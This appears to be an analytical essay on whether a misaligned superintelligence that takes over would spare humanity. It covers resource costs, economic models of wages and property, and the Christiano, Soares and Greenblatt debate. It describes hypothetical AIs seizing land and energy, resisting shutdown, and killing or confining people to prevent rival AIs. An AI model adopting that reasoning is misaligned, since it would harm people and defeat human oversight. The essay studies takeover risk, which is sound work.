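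A kilogram needs only about 63 million joules, or 17 kilowatt-hours, to escape Earth's gravity, which is about as much electricity as a British home uses in two days. Most of the expense is the rocket, since only a few per cent of its launch mass reaches orbit. An AI might avoid most of this cost by launching a small factory that could build more factories from material in space. If that worked, the AI might need less of Earth than human industry uses now.

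But every AI would have to start on Earth, where the mines, power stations and chip factories are. An AI that meant to leave would need them to build whatever it sent into space. People have long known that asteroids contain metal, yet they still dig mines in Australia because it is cheaper. An AI would find it easier than people do to work in space, but it would also find it easier to work on Earth. It could do both, because sending machines into space would not stop it from using Earth's resources.

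Most of the later steps depend on technology that doesn't exist.

| Step | Does the technology exist? |
|---|---|
| Run on existing data centres and power stations | Yes, but people maintain them |
| Run mines, chip factories and power stations without people | No |
| Supply 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts from fusion | No |
| Build factories in space out of asteroids | No |
| Surround the Sun with collectors | No |
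| Take Earth apart for its material | No |

None of these steps breaks a known law of physics, and superintelligence might speed up their development. But some threaten people more than others. An AI that had taken only the second step would still depend on Earth for everything and might want much of its land, fuel and water.

Taking Earth apart would come last, because an AI could not use most of Earth's atoms until it already had most of the Sun's energy. Pulling all of Earth's matter away from its own gravity would take more than 2 × 10³² joules. The sunlight that falls on Earth would take over 40 million years to supply that much energy, while the Sun's whole output would supply it in about a week. Human bodies are a negligible source of material, since all of them together make up about one part in 15 trillion of Earth's mass. People would be in far more danger from changes to Earth's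 surface, which could make it too hot or too dark to live on.

The collectors would also need a lot of material. At one kilogram per square metre, a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would have more than a hundred times the mass of the asteroid belt, so the AI would have to take apart a planet. Mercury has just about enough mass, and its gravity is weaker than Earth's. A shell at a tenth of the distance would need only a hundredth as much material. Anything orbiting closer to the Sun than Earth does would move around it faster, so a fixed gap in the shell wouldn't stay lined up with Earth. Each collector would instead have to turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun, which would be a small difficulty for anything able to build the shell.

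How much an AI would give up by sparing Earth therefore depends on when it does so. Its power use would have to double about 14 times to get from the level of today's data centres to the 1 per cent level, and another 38 times to reach the whole output of the Sun. Nearly all of that growth would have to happen away from Earth, and by the end Earth would be worth almost nothing to the AI by comparison. At the beginning, however, Earth is all the AI has, so leaving people enough land, water and cool air might slow its growth in the first years.

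How much that delay would matter depends on the AI's situation. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years before it swells into a red giant. If the AI left a gap in the shell for Earth that whole time, it would lose as much sunlight as it would by finishing the shell 2.3 years late. A patient AI with no rivals would lose very little either way. For an AI in a race, a two-year delay might be much worse than the gap, because a rival could use that time to reach the Sun first.

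## Could people keep their share through trade and property?

Gorillas have nothing to sell to the people who cut roads through their forests, and they don't own the land they live on. People, by contrast, can work for wages, own land and companies, and go to court. A machine that needed their land or energy could buy it from them, so perhaps people could live alongside far more capable machines by trading with them. People would need to earn enough to pay for food and shelter, and the machines would have to keep their agreements.

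### Trading with someone who is better at everything

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than a trading partner would, even if the partner is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo explained the idea in 1817. In MIRI's essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. The example works the same way with an AI in place of the richer country and people in place of the poorer one.

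| Hours of work | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To have 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

The AI is faster at both jobs, but in the time it takes to make one hot dog it could make 2.25 buns, while people could make only 1.5 buns in the time they take to make one. Both sides therefore gain if people make all their own hot dogs and 15 more, then trade the extra 15 for 30 of the AI's buns. People get two buns per hot dog, which is more than the 1.5 they give up to make it and less than the 2.25 the AI would give up. The trade saves the AI an hour of work and saves people five.

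The theory of comparative advantage is sound, and it implies that people would still have something to offer a machine that could do everything better. It does not determine how much they would get in return. In an interview with Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek said the theory shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that the weaker side can make a living from it. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on LessWrong, adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

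The example also assumes that people are available to work and need no food, land or fuel beyond what goes into the hot dogs.

### When machines can use the same land

Suppose a plot of land and the energy to farm it keep one person alive for a year, and this person's work is worth 1 unit. Machines could use the same land and energy to produce 10 units. Whoever owns the machines, or the machines themselves if they can own things, would then pay up to 10 units to rent the plot. The person might earn 1.2 units instead of 1 by specialising and trading with the machines, but the rent would rise to nearly 10, which a tenant couldn't pay.

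Both sides gain from the trade in work, but the person still can't afford to live. Subsistence is the least food, energy, land and other goods a person can live on, and its price depends on what else those goods could be used for. Total output goes up by 9 units when the machines take over the plot, so a market would encourage the change even if no one wished the tenant harm. The tenant's wage might still buy more of some things than before, such as films or legal advice that machines produce very cheaply.

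Horses could pull carts just as well after engines arrived, and a farmer with a tractor could still have found a job for one, but the job was often worth less than the horse's hay and pasture. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Many were sent to slaughter. In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon points out that people still keep some horses for entertainment, but that no economic law guarantees people as many jobs as they want or wages above any particular level.

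The comparison with horses works well for wages and less well for everything else. Horses owned nothing and had no say in whether their owners fed, sold or bred them, and their owners could save money by getting rid of them. People have savings, votes and relatives, and most governments now pay some people who cannot work. Yudkowsky's other example, the European settlement of the Americas, is closer in this respect because Native Americans had their own claims to the land. They did trade with Europeans, but he argues that Europeans could get more from the land than from the labour of the people living on it. Settlers overrode the Native Americans' claims, often by force, which comparative advantage does not describe.

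### Noah Smith's case for human jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known recent argument on the hopeful side in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argued that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid work however good AI became. His argument relies on computing power staying scarce. If an hour of computing can go towards designing a very valuable drug, using it to do someone's accounts produces much less value. It would make sense to pay a person to do the accounts, even though the AI would do them better, and the pay could be very good as the economy grew richer.

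Smith said his argument holds only if AIs and people are not competing for the same scarce resources. He accepted that people could be in trouble if they had to outbid AIs for the electricity to run farm machinery and the land to grow crops. In a 2026 repost of the essay, he complained that most readers thought he had promised good jobs for ever, when he had said only that they were possible.

Whether people could keep their share through trade depends a great deal on what keeps computing scarce. A shortage of memory chips would protect wages because people don't need the chips to live, but a shortage of land or electricity would not, because people need both. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that computing will stay scarce relative to human labour partly because no software, however clever, can remove the need for land, capital and electricity. That may well be true, but the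 same shortage that kept people in work could make their food unaffordable.

Econlib also argues that chips can become only about 140 times denser before a transistor gate is as narrow as a carbon atom. But that figure compares lengths, and a chip that shrank in both directions could in principle become nearly 20,000 times denser. A limit on each chip also doesn't limit how many chips a company can make. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman objects that Smith's argument depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world so different from the one economists had in mind. One obvious example is the assumption that the supply of workers is fixed. Ricardo's countries could not copy their workforces, but companies will keep adding AI workers as long as each one earns more than it costs to build and run.

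### What happens to wages when machines multiply

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) model an economy in which machines can replace workers completely. Output is *Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is capital such as tools and buildings, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. An extra unit of machine labour makes capital scarcer relative to labour and lowers the wage. At the margin, everything workers lose from the lower wage goes to the owners of capital.

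For instance, if output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, an economy with 100 units of capital and 100 workers produces 100, and each worker earns 0.5. Adding machines that do the work of 300 people doubles output to 200 but halves the wage to 0.25. If investors then build capital up to 400 units, output reaches 400 and the wage returns to 0.5. Workers are then no worse off than before, but their share of total income has dropped from a half to an eighth.

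The wage recovers only if people can make more of the other input. If that input is land, they can't, so the wage doesn't recover from 0.25 and falls further as more machines arrive, while landowners take the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that inputs nobody can reproduce, such as land and other natural resources, eventually limit growth, and that the owners of these inputs end up with all the rents while real wages fall. Even if wages still buy the same amount of manufactured goods, workers can lose because they need housing and the price of land for it rises.

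They accept that superintelligent machines might remove each limit in turn, for example by collecting energy beyond Earth. That would help people if it happened before energy on Earth became too expensive for them.

### An economy that treats people and machines alike

Korinek has gone further in models that drop the usual distinction between people as consumers and machines as equipment. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes his explanation that "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," but the economic function is the same. Both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. This can accurately describe where resources go even if the machines are not conscious and don't want anything.

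In the version set out by Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, a population of either kind grows when each member gets more than its subsistence needs and shrinks when each gets less. Thomas Malthus described human populations in this way in 1798. Output in the simplest case is

*Y* = *T*^α (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−α),

where *T* is a fixed resource such as land, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ say how productive each one is.

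Suppose, for example, that α is a half and there are 100 units of land. Every human and every machine needs one unit of output a year, and a machine does the work of ten people. The table gives the population at which each case settles.

| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Wage, as a share of what a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with no machines in existence | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Humans | 278 | 222 | 10% |
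| Half each | 203 | 556 | 7% |
| Machines | 0 | 1,000 | 5% |

Wages are below subsistence in every row, even the first, where people make up the difference with income from land. When people own all the land, the arrival of machines cuts their wages by four-fifths but still leaves them much better off, because their income from land rises so much. If the human population stayed at 100 instead of growing, each person would have 2.6 times what they needed. When the machines own the land, people have only their wages, which cover a twentieth of the cost of staying alive.

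In the last row, 1,000 machines work, consume what they produce and maintain themselves with no people at all. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, calls this an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines". The example also counters the common reassurance that businesses will always need human customers.

Korinek then states a more general result, which he calls the iron law of population or, as a joke, the law of iron population. If machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

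- AIs have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond what the machines need to run.
- AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
- Human labour is essential for making something that AIs cannot do without.

The third condition holds today because people build and maintain the power stations and chip factories, but many companies are trying to change that. The second would require machines with no use for sunny land, fuel or fresh water, which is hard to imagine while they remain on Earth. That leaves the first condition. The result is more pessimistic than the table, in which people who own half the land keep doing well however productive the machines become. The result and the table are consistent only if AIs that can own some property end up with nearly all of it.

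Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why people might lose their share by selling land to AIs, even if each sale looked sensible to the seller. People may be less patient than machines and sell land to spend the money now. AIs may also earn more from the land than any human buyer could, so they would offer a higher price.

They expect people to do well at first, because AIs will mostly need things like silicon, which people have little other use for, and people will benefit from what the machines produce. Prices of land and energy would rise sharply only later. Even then nobody would have to starve, since the population would shrink if enough people decided they could not afford children. *The economics of transformative AI*, which summarises one of Korinek's later talks, describes a similar path for wages, which probably rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse. If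 so, healthy wages in the coming years would be poor evidence that they will last.

Korinek suggests that the process may have begun, because technology companies are absorbing more resources, and both programmers and land in Silicon Valley have become expensive. This is weak evidence, since any booming industry pushes up the price of what it uses, and these companies still sell to people and pay human shareholders.

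### Living on property instead of wages

In all these models, people's survival depends far more on their property than on their wages. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on futures with many competing powers, draws the same distinction. If machines replace workers cheaply and governments protect property, wages fall to about the price of a machine that does the same job, which may be too little to live on. The owners of capital then receive all the income and become very rich.

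Most people own little land and few shares, so this outcome would be terrible for many of them even though it would be good for humanity's total wealth. In principle, people know how to solve this problem. Korinek and Stiglitz note that a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so a government could tax the rising rents and pay the proceeds to everyone with little harm to production. Korinek told Pethokoukis that another solution would be to give many people a share of capital.

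To stop people selling everything, Korinek and Stiglitz propose a human "reservation". People would keep the scarce resources they started with, and the law would forbid them to transfer these to AIs. Since energy is used up, people would need permanent rights to a yearly supply. Alternatively, they could receive an income that rose with the prices of land and energy. The occupant of the plot in the example would turn down 10 units a year in rent, because no landlord could evict them and no one could buy them out. The proposal would reduce people's freedom, since those who urgently needed money could not raise it by selling what they owned.

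The proposal works only while people's property rights are enforced. Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that all of it assumes superintelligent AIs won't use their powers to cancel those rights. In another footnote, they observe that the people who enforced property rights in the past weren't always the most intelligent, and that people could threaten to switch off AIs not much cleverer than themselves. But if the gap in intelligence became too wide, they think, people could no more enforce their rights than a two-year-old could against adults.

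A two-year-old can own a house because adults enforce the child's title, and a relative who stole the house would have to answer to a court. People might keep their property in the same way if some of the powerful AIs were on their side, or if the AIs had set up courts that they were unwilling to undermine. The Batwa had no such protection when Uganda turned their forest into a national park.

### What would make a dominant AI respect a title?

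In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans considers a world with no courts. He borrows the "jungle equilibrium" from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who in 2007 modelled an economy in which stronger agents can simply take what weaker ones have. An allocation is an equilibrium when nobody wants to take anything more from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, the only equilibrium is the one in which it has everything.

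However, the AI must use resources to become stronger. Suppose that people hold 100 units between them, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and that becoming stronger than a fraction *s* of them uses 80*s*² of the AI's units. The AI does best at *s* = 0.625, where it takes 62.5 units and uses 31.25. It could overpower everyone and still gain 20 units, but it leaves the strongest people alone because the extra strength needed to overpower them would use more units than they own. If becoming stronger uses only 40*s*² units, the AI does best by taking everything. A dominant AI would be in this second position, but people would keep their property, even from an AI that cared nothing for them, if they could make overpowering them take more resources than they own.

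Gans's main argument is that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would avoid gaining power if it were intelligent enough to foresee the consequences. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it needs a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and, having a different goal, would take its resources as well, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI has the same problem controlling its creation that people have controlling theirs, so it would leave the specialist switched off. It could safely switch on a research specialist, which would have no power to take anything and would have the same reason not to create a power specialist of its own.

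This argument is clever, and people who fear AI already accept its premise that creating a more powerful agent is dangerous. But its assumptions are demanding. Gans himself says the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goal, and he leaves open whether one could. An AI might also run many copies of itself, all with the same goal of making paperclips, so there would be no conflict of interest between the AI and its copies. And an AI would not need to create a power specialist if people had already put it in charge of weapons or power grids.

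He concludes that self-restrained AIs could get resources only through voluntary trade, so they could not make people worse off. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The tenant on the plot loses a home through a voluntary trade between the landlord and the machines. Korinek and Stiglitz show that a new buyer can make people poorer just by raising the price of what they need.

Gans also suggests that AIs might gain more from the protection of property rights than from violating them. This is most plausible where there are many AIs of similar strength, each of which could lose its own property if the rules broke down. People might then benefit from rules that AIs kept to protect themselves. But the AIs could respect each other's property and ignore people's. European settlers in the Americas did much the same to Native Americans. Gans's model can't represent this possibility because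 it rules out coalitions.

### Ants, contracts and legal rights for AIs

People who expect machines to take what they want often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, finds the comparison misleading because the main obstacle to trading with ants is that people can't explain an offer to them, whereas an AI could explain an offer to people. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as mending cracks in places too small for people to reach, or leave a kitchen when asked, and people would gladly pay them in sugar. Grace therefore thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing people want or that people could simply take it, is broadly wrong.

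She is right about ants, and her argument shows that trade can be worthwhile even when one side is far superior. It doesn't show that trade would last. An AI would compare the value of people's work with the value of their land, and agents like those in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trade only while force would gain them less. An ant would also work for an amount of sugar that people would hardly miss, whereas a person needs a great deal of food and energy.

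For trade to last, each side must also believe that the other will keep its side of the deal. At present, an AI that did a job in exchange for a promise could not enforce that promise. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that without such rights, people and misaligned AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack first.

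Suppose an AI and people each get 2 from living in peace. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 3 and leaves the other with 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose enforceable contracts make trade possible and raise the value of peace to each side from 2 to 4. An AI that expects people to keep the peace does better by keeping it too, since an attack would bring only 3. If it expects an attack, it will still attack, so the two sides also need some reason to trust each other.

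The proposal could work well for AIs roughly as powerful as people, because they would have something to fear from a fight. It would do much less to restrain a dominant AI. If an attack were worth 10 to that AI, because it was certain to win and could use all of people's land, trade worth 4 would not deter it. Salib and Goldstein's best hope is that a long period of profitable trade would leave AIs with property, habits and institutions that they did not want to destroy.

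In Korinek's models, by contrast, the first condition for long-run human survival is that AIs have no property rights. Such rights would let them buy up land. The two proposals respond to different dangers, since banning AI property gives AIs a grievance and something to gain by force, while allowing it gives them a lawful way to outbid people. A law could try to combine the proposals by letting AIs own machines, patents and money but no farmland and no share of a reserved supply of energy. AIs would then have something to lose, though they would still want the land.

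### Losing land and influence without a fight

Property also depends on governments, and governments might change. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI trying to seize power. They say economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems can't run without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have some reason to keep people educated and fed.

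If AI did this work, the reasons would weaken. Companies that insisted on human managers would lose business to those that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need for its citizens' consent. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies enriched by AI could spend money to change laws and public opinion. The value of shares and land depends on the law, so people who lived on their property and contributed nothing the state needed would be relying on its goodwill to leave the law alone.

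Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer while nearly all economic activity goes on without regard to what they want. This resembles a gorilla's life in a good reserve. In absolute disempowerment, the whole species faces the tenant's problem. People struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop supplying things that only people use.

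States that live on oil money offer a partial test, since they depend less than others on their citizens' work. Some treat their citizens harshly and others generously. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, invests much of the income for the whole population. So a state can keep serving people whose taxes it hardly needs, at least if its institutions are already good. But every oil state still needs people to police its streets and run its ministries, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that would not need people even for that work.

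In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but ignore feedback that would hold the process back. People interpret what is happening to them and act on it, as depositors do when a rumour leads them to empty a sound bank. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who writes that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, countries that take different paths, and sudden reversals.

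It seems unlikely that billions of people would quietly let machines price them out of food. Korinek and Stiglitz call resistance rational for workers who lose from automation without compensation, and they think innovators in a democracy would be wise to share their gains. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. That explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't make a good outcome much more likely, since he also thinks the conflict over AI could be the most disruptive part.

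People would also have less power to resist as their labour became less necessary. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has to listen to wage earners. A human reservation or a limit on what AIs may own would therefore be easiest to win while production still depends on human labour. If Korinek is right about the path of wages, most people would be getting richer during those years and would see little reason to ask for either.

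## Would a little care be enough to spare people?

A dominant AI would respect people's property only if it chose to, so much depends on whether it would care about people at all. Even slight concern might be enough to save them, because the AI could spare Earth and still use nearly all of the Sun's output.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for this view in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), an essay by Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares on why an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them. Christiano answered that the AI would gain so few resources by killing people that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions, not 99 per cent.

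### How little would it cost?

Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, mostly by saving it time. An AI that built as fast as possible would ruin the climate and kill many people by accident, and he thinks keeping Earth fit to live on might delay it by about a month. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, but so slowly that an AI would lose well under a billionth of them in a month. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt also estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

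Soares mentions that an AI could also use living things as fuel. He recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. The figure is roughly right, since land plants hold about 110 million joules per square metre on average and the ground receives about 15 million joules of sunlight a day. But all the plants on land then hold only about as much energy as the land receives from the sun in a week, which would matter only to an AI that wanted energy very quickly.

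A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Christiano points out that humanity would pay far more than that for many goals, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it.

### Caring about the wrong thing

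Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for people. He did not expect an AI to have the right kind of concern by luck. He thought making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that would last as it became more capable and thought about its goals, was almost as hard as giving it good values altogether.

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something resembling people. It might then replace people with a version it liked better, which he counts as killing them. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might greatly change the animals as a result. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, his book with Yudkowsky, adds that acting nicely 95 per cent of the time does not make an AI 95 per cent nice.

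In a related exchange, Christiano answered that people trying to help a weaker species would normally ask what it wanted, and that most would try something else if the creatures objected to being replaced. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to each small change and end up as something they would never have chosen to become. But he moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might alter people to suit itself instead of killing them.

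Christiano is right that ordinary kindness includes respecting what others want, and that it doesn't take a perfect theory of human values to see that people don't want to die. But his evidence that minds tend to be kind in this way comes from a single species.

### A share of its wealth, or a fixed price?

Suppose an AI could reach a billion galaxies and would lose one of them by sparing people. If it sets aside a billionth of whatever it has for people, they survive. But an AI could care about people without setting aside any fixed share. Suppose it scores the future as

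*U* = *G* + *v*,

where *G* is the number of galaxies it uses and *v* is a bonus it gets only if people survive. This AI spares people only if *v* is greater than 1, so their survival must be worth more to it than a whole galaxy. If it valued humanity as much as a million stars, it would still let everyone die, because a large galaxy has about a hundred billion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about agents that care to some extent has the same implication.

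The result is very different if each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the one before. With the score ln *G* + *v*, losing one of a billion galaxies lowers the score by about a billionth of a point, so any *v* above that is enough for the AI to spare people. Whether slight care saves people therefore depends on how the AI values very large amounts of resources, as well as on how much it likes people.

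A reader's comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that an agent can care slightly about something and still devote no resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount turns out to be. He added that even people who mostly want to do the greatest total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

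That is probably true of people, who have many competing wants and strong feelings against killing. The reader thought it a poor guide to a machine trained by rewards. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would prefer, but the argument that sparing people would take few resources needs more support than an AI's probable preference for a world with people over an otherwise identical one without them.

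### Would Bernard Arnault pay?

Yudkowsky's comparison of Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion answers a cruder argument than Christiano's. According to MIRI's essay, Arnault may have done good in the world, but even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before buying three billion things. There are far more than three billion things he could buy, so a low price doesn't make any particular purchase likely.

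But Arnault is selective, and was willing to pay a great deal for something he knew and valued. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, his family and company pledged €200 million towards rebuilding the cathedral, nearly three million times $77. An AI would know humanity at least as well as Arnault knows Notre-Dame, because people would have built the AI and written much of what it had read. However, it could know people very well without valuing them.

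Arnault also has a reason to refuse strangers: giving $77 to everyone alive would cost more than $600 billion, which he doesn't have. An AI wouldn't have that reason to refuse to spare Earth, because there is only one Earth. But a reader of Greenblatt's post suggests that an AI might care as much about a vast number of other things, and that it couldn't delay its expansion for all of them.

The stakes are different too. A stranger who doesn't get $77 from Arnault is no worse off than before, whereas people would die without sunlight. They also already have the sunlight, so the AI would be taking it from them. Many people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't steal $77 from one, let alone kill for it. This difference matters only to an AI that objects to stealing or killing, but Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't show that an AI would have no such objection.

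### What people pay to keep gorillas

A billionth of the world's yearly output is a little over $100,000, about what Rwanda charges 80 tourists to visit gorillas. People therefore spend far more than a billionth of their income on gorillas, and this spending has helped the mountain gorilla recover. This is good evidence that a dominant species can care enough about a weaker one to pay for its survival.

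But that level of care has not been enough for most gorillas. Western lowland gorillas kept declining while people elsewhere paid to see and protect mountain gorillas. Their forest is so large that guarding it would take much more money, and the people hunting them were mostly not the people who wanted to save them. A single dominant AI could stop its own machines from harming people, but if there were many AIs, those that cared about people might have to restrain those that didn't.

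Even where people protect gorillas well, they still decide how much forest the gorillas get, which groups have daily visitors and when a vet treats one. Conservationists want a healthy population, but nobody plans to turn the surrounding farms back into forest to make room for a million mountain gorillas. An AI with a similar attitude to people might think that a few thousand of them were plenty, in which case nearly everyone now alive could die even though the species survived.

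Soares thinks an AI that enjoyed having people around, as some people enjoy having horses, would not kill them as long as there was nothing it would rather make from the same material. But although people's affection for horses has kept them around, there are far fewer than there used to be.

### Survival without control

An AI could keep people alive in ways they would hate. Greenblatt says that an AI that cared very little about people might boil the oceans and keep them in shelters, or scan their brains and run the scans as software. He thinks running people as software would use the fewest resources and keeping Earth habitable would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI has. The table compares these outcomes with one in which people stay in charge.

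| What the AI does | Cost to the AI | Do people survive? | Are conditions good? | Do people control their future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs scans of their brains | Perhaps a trillionth of its resources | Disputed | Up to the AI | No |
| Keeps them in shelters | Less than a habitable Earth | Yes | Up to the AI | No |
| Leaves Earth habitable | Probably under a billionth | Yes | Possibly | Only in local matters |
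| Lets people correct it or shut it down | Possibly everything it wants | Probably | Up to people | Yes |

People disagree about whether a scan would be the same person. Greenblatt counts scanning someone without consent as death unless that person would accept it after thinking it over. A reader comments that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to keep in a zoo.

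The argument that sparing people would take few resources applies to survival much better than to control. An AI could leave people some land and sunlight and still use the rest of the universe as it likes. But if it let people shut it down, they might stop it from using anything at all. It might let them run their own towns, since this would take little from it, but it would have a strong reason to stop them from building another superintelligence. People might then live very well, but like gorillas in a well-run reserve, they would have lost control in Russell's sense.

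### Reasons to kill people that don't depend on wanting resources

Soares gives another reason why an indifferent AI would kill people. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be able to fight the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all and stopping every secret attempt.

This reason weakens the argument that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, because the AI would have to accept the risk they pose as well as give up the land and energy they use. Suppose that leaving people free would raise an AI's chance of losing everything by one in a million. Its expected loss would be a millionth of its resources. An AI willing to give up only a billionth for people's sake would not accept an expected loss a thousand times larger.

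A dominant AI could reduce the risk people pose to it by guarding them instead of killing them. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself against humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another reader of Soares's essay argues that several superintelligent guards for every person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive. These are good arguments if the AI has already taken over. But people would be most dangerous to it while it was still taking over, before it had the guards or enough resources to spare them easily.

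Christiano himself thinks an indifferent AI that wants resources is a less likely cause of human extinction than the following:

- **War between AIs.** Taking people's resources or building a few days faster would hardly change what AIs as a whole end up with, but it could decide which of them gets most of it.
- **A takeover by weak AIs.** An AI that couldn't easily control people might kill many of them to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to make itself safe.
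- **Other preferences.** An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, hate delay, or simply dislike people.

Soares gives less weight to war because he expects one AI to get so far ahead that any fight would be short. If he is right, that AI might also have less need to kill people for its own safety. If there were many AIs of similar strength, each could be too threatened by the others to set aside any resources for people.

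If keeping people alive takes so few resources that an AI would do it out of a slight liking for them, a slight dislike could also be enough for it to kill them. A reader of Greenblatt's post adds that an AI with a weak wish to do something for Earth might get rid of people to make the planet more beautiful or save its ecosystem.

Killing people would also have disadvantages for an AI at first. Greenblatt notes that an AI might need human allies for a while, and that killing large numbers of people while it was still gaining power could provoke a strong response. He was moderately persuaded by the observation that human coups usually kill a small part of a country's population. Other readers answered that coup leaders spare people partly because they want someone to govern, or because other countries would impose sanctions. Both reasons would be much weaker for an AI that could run its own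 factories.

### Bargains with distant agents

An AI might spare people because someone else cared about them. Greenblatt suggests that it could expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. He also considers acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do. For example, a civilisation too far away to contact might use some of its resources in ways an AI here would like, if it predicted that the AI would spare people in return.

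Christiano also suggests that people who had kept control somewhere else could run simulations of AIs that believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the AIs that treated people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people just in case.

Soares calls one version of this reasoning "mumbojumbo", but he accepts that an AI might record people's brains and sell the records to aliens. The buyers might not want what people want. One reader of Greenblatt's post expects many buyers to prefer "a pretty nice zoo", or people stored unchanged as curiosities. These bargains could give an AI a reason to preserve people but not to let them live as they choose.

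### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He calls his post low-effort and the subject very speculative. The table gives his figures for each cause, all of which assume a takeover.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider estimate |
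|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not already killed everyone | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

He first assumes an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, or be in a race where sparing people would slow them down. They might also never act on such a low priority, as often happens in human organisations. Together, these figures give about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and saves people from industrial growth. He then adjusts the result slightly for the chance that AIs care much more than that, and adds the other causes. He estimates that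 in the futures without extinction, about 35 per cent of people still die on average.

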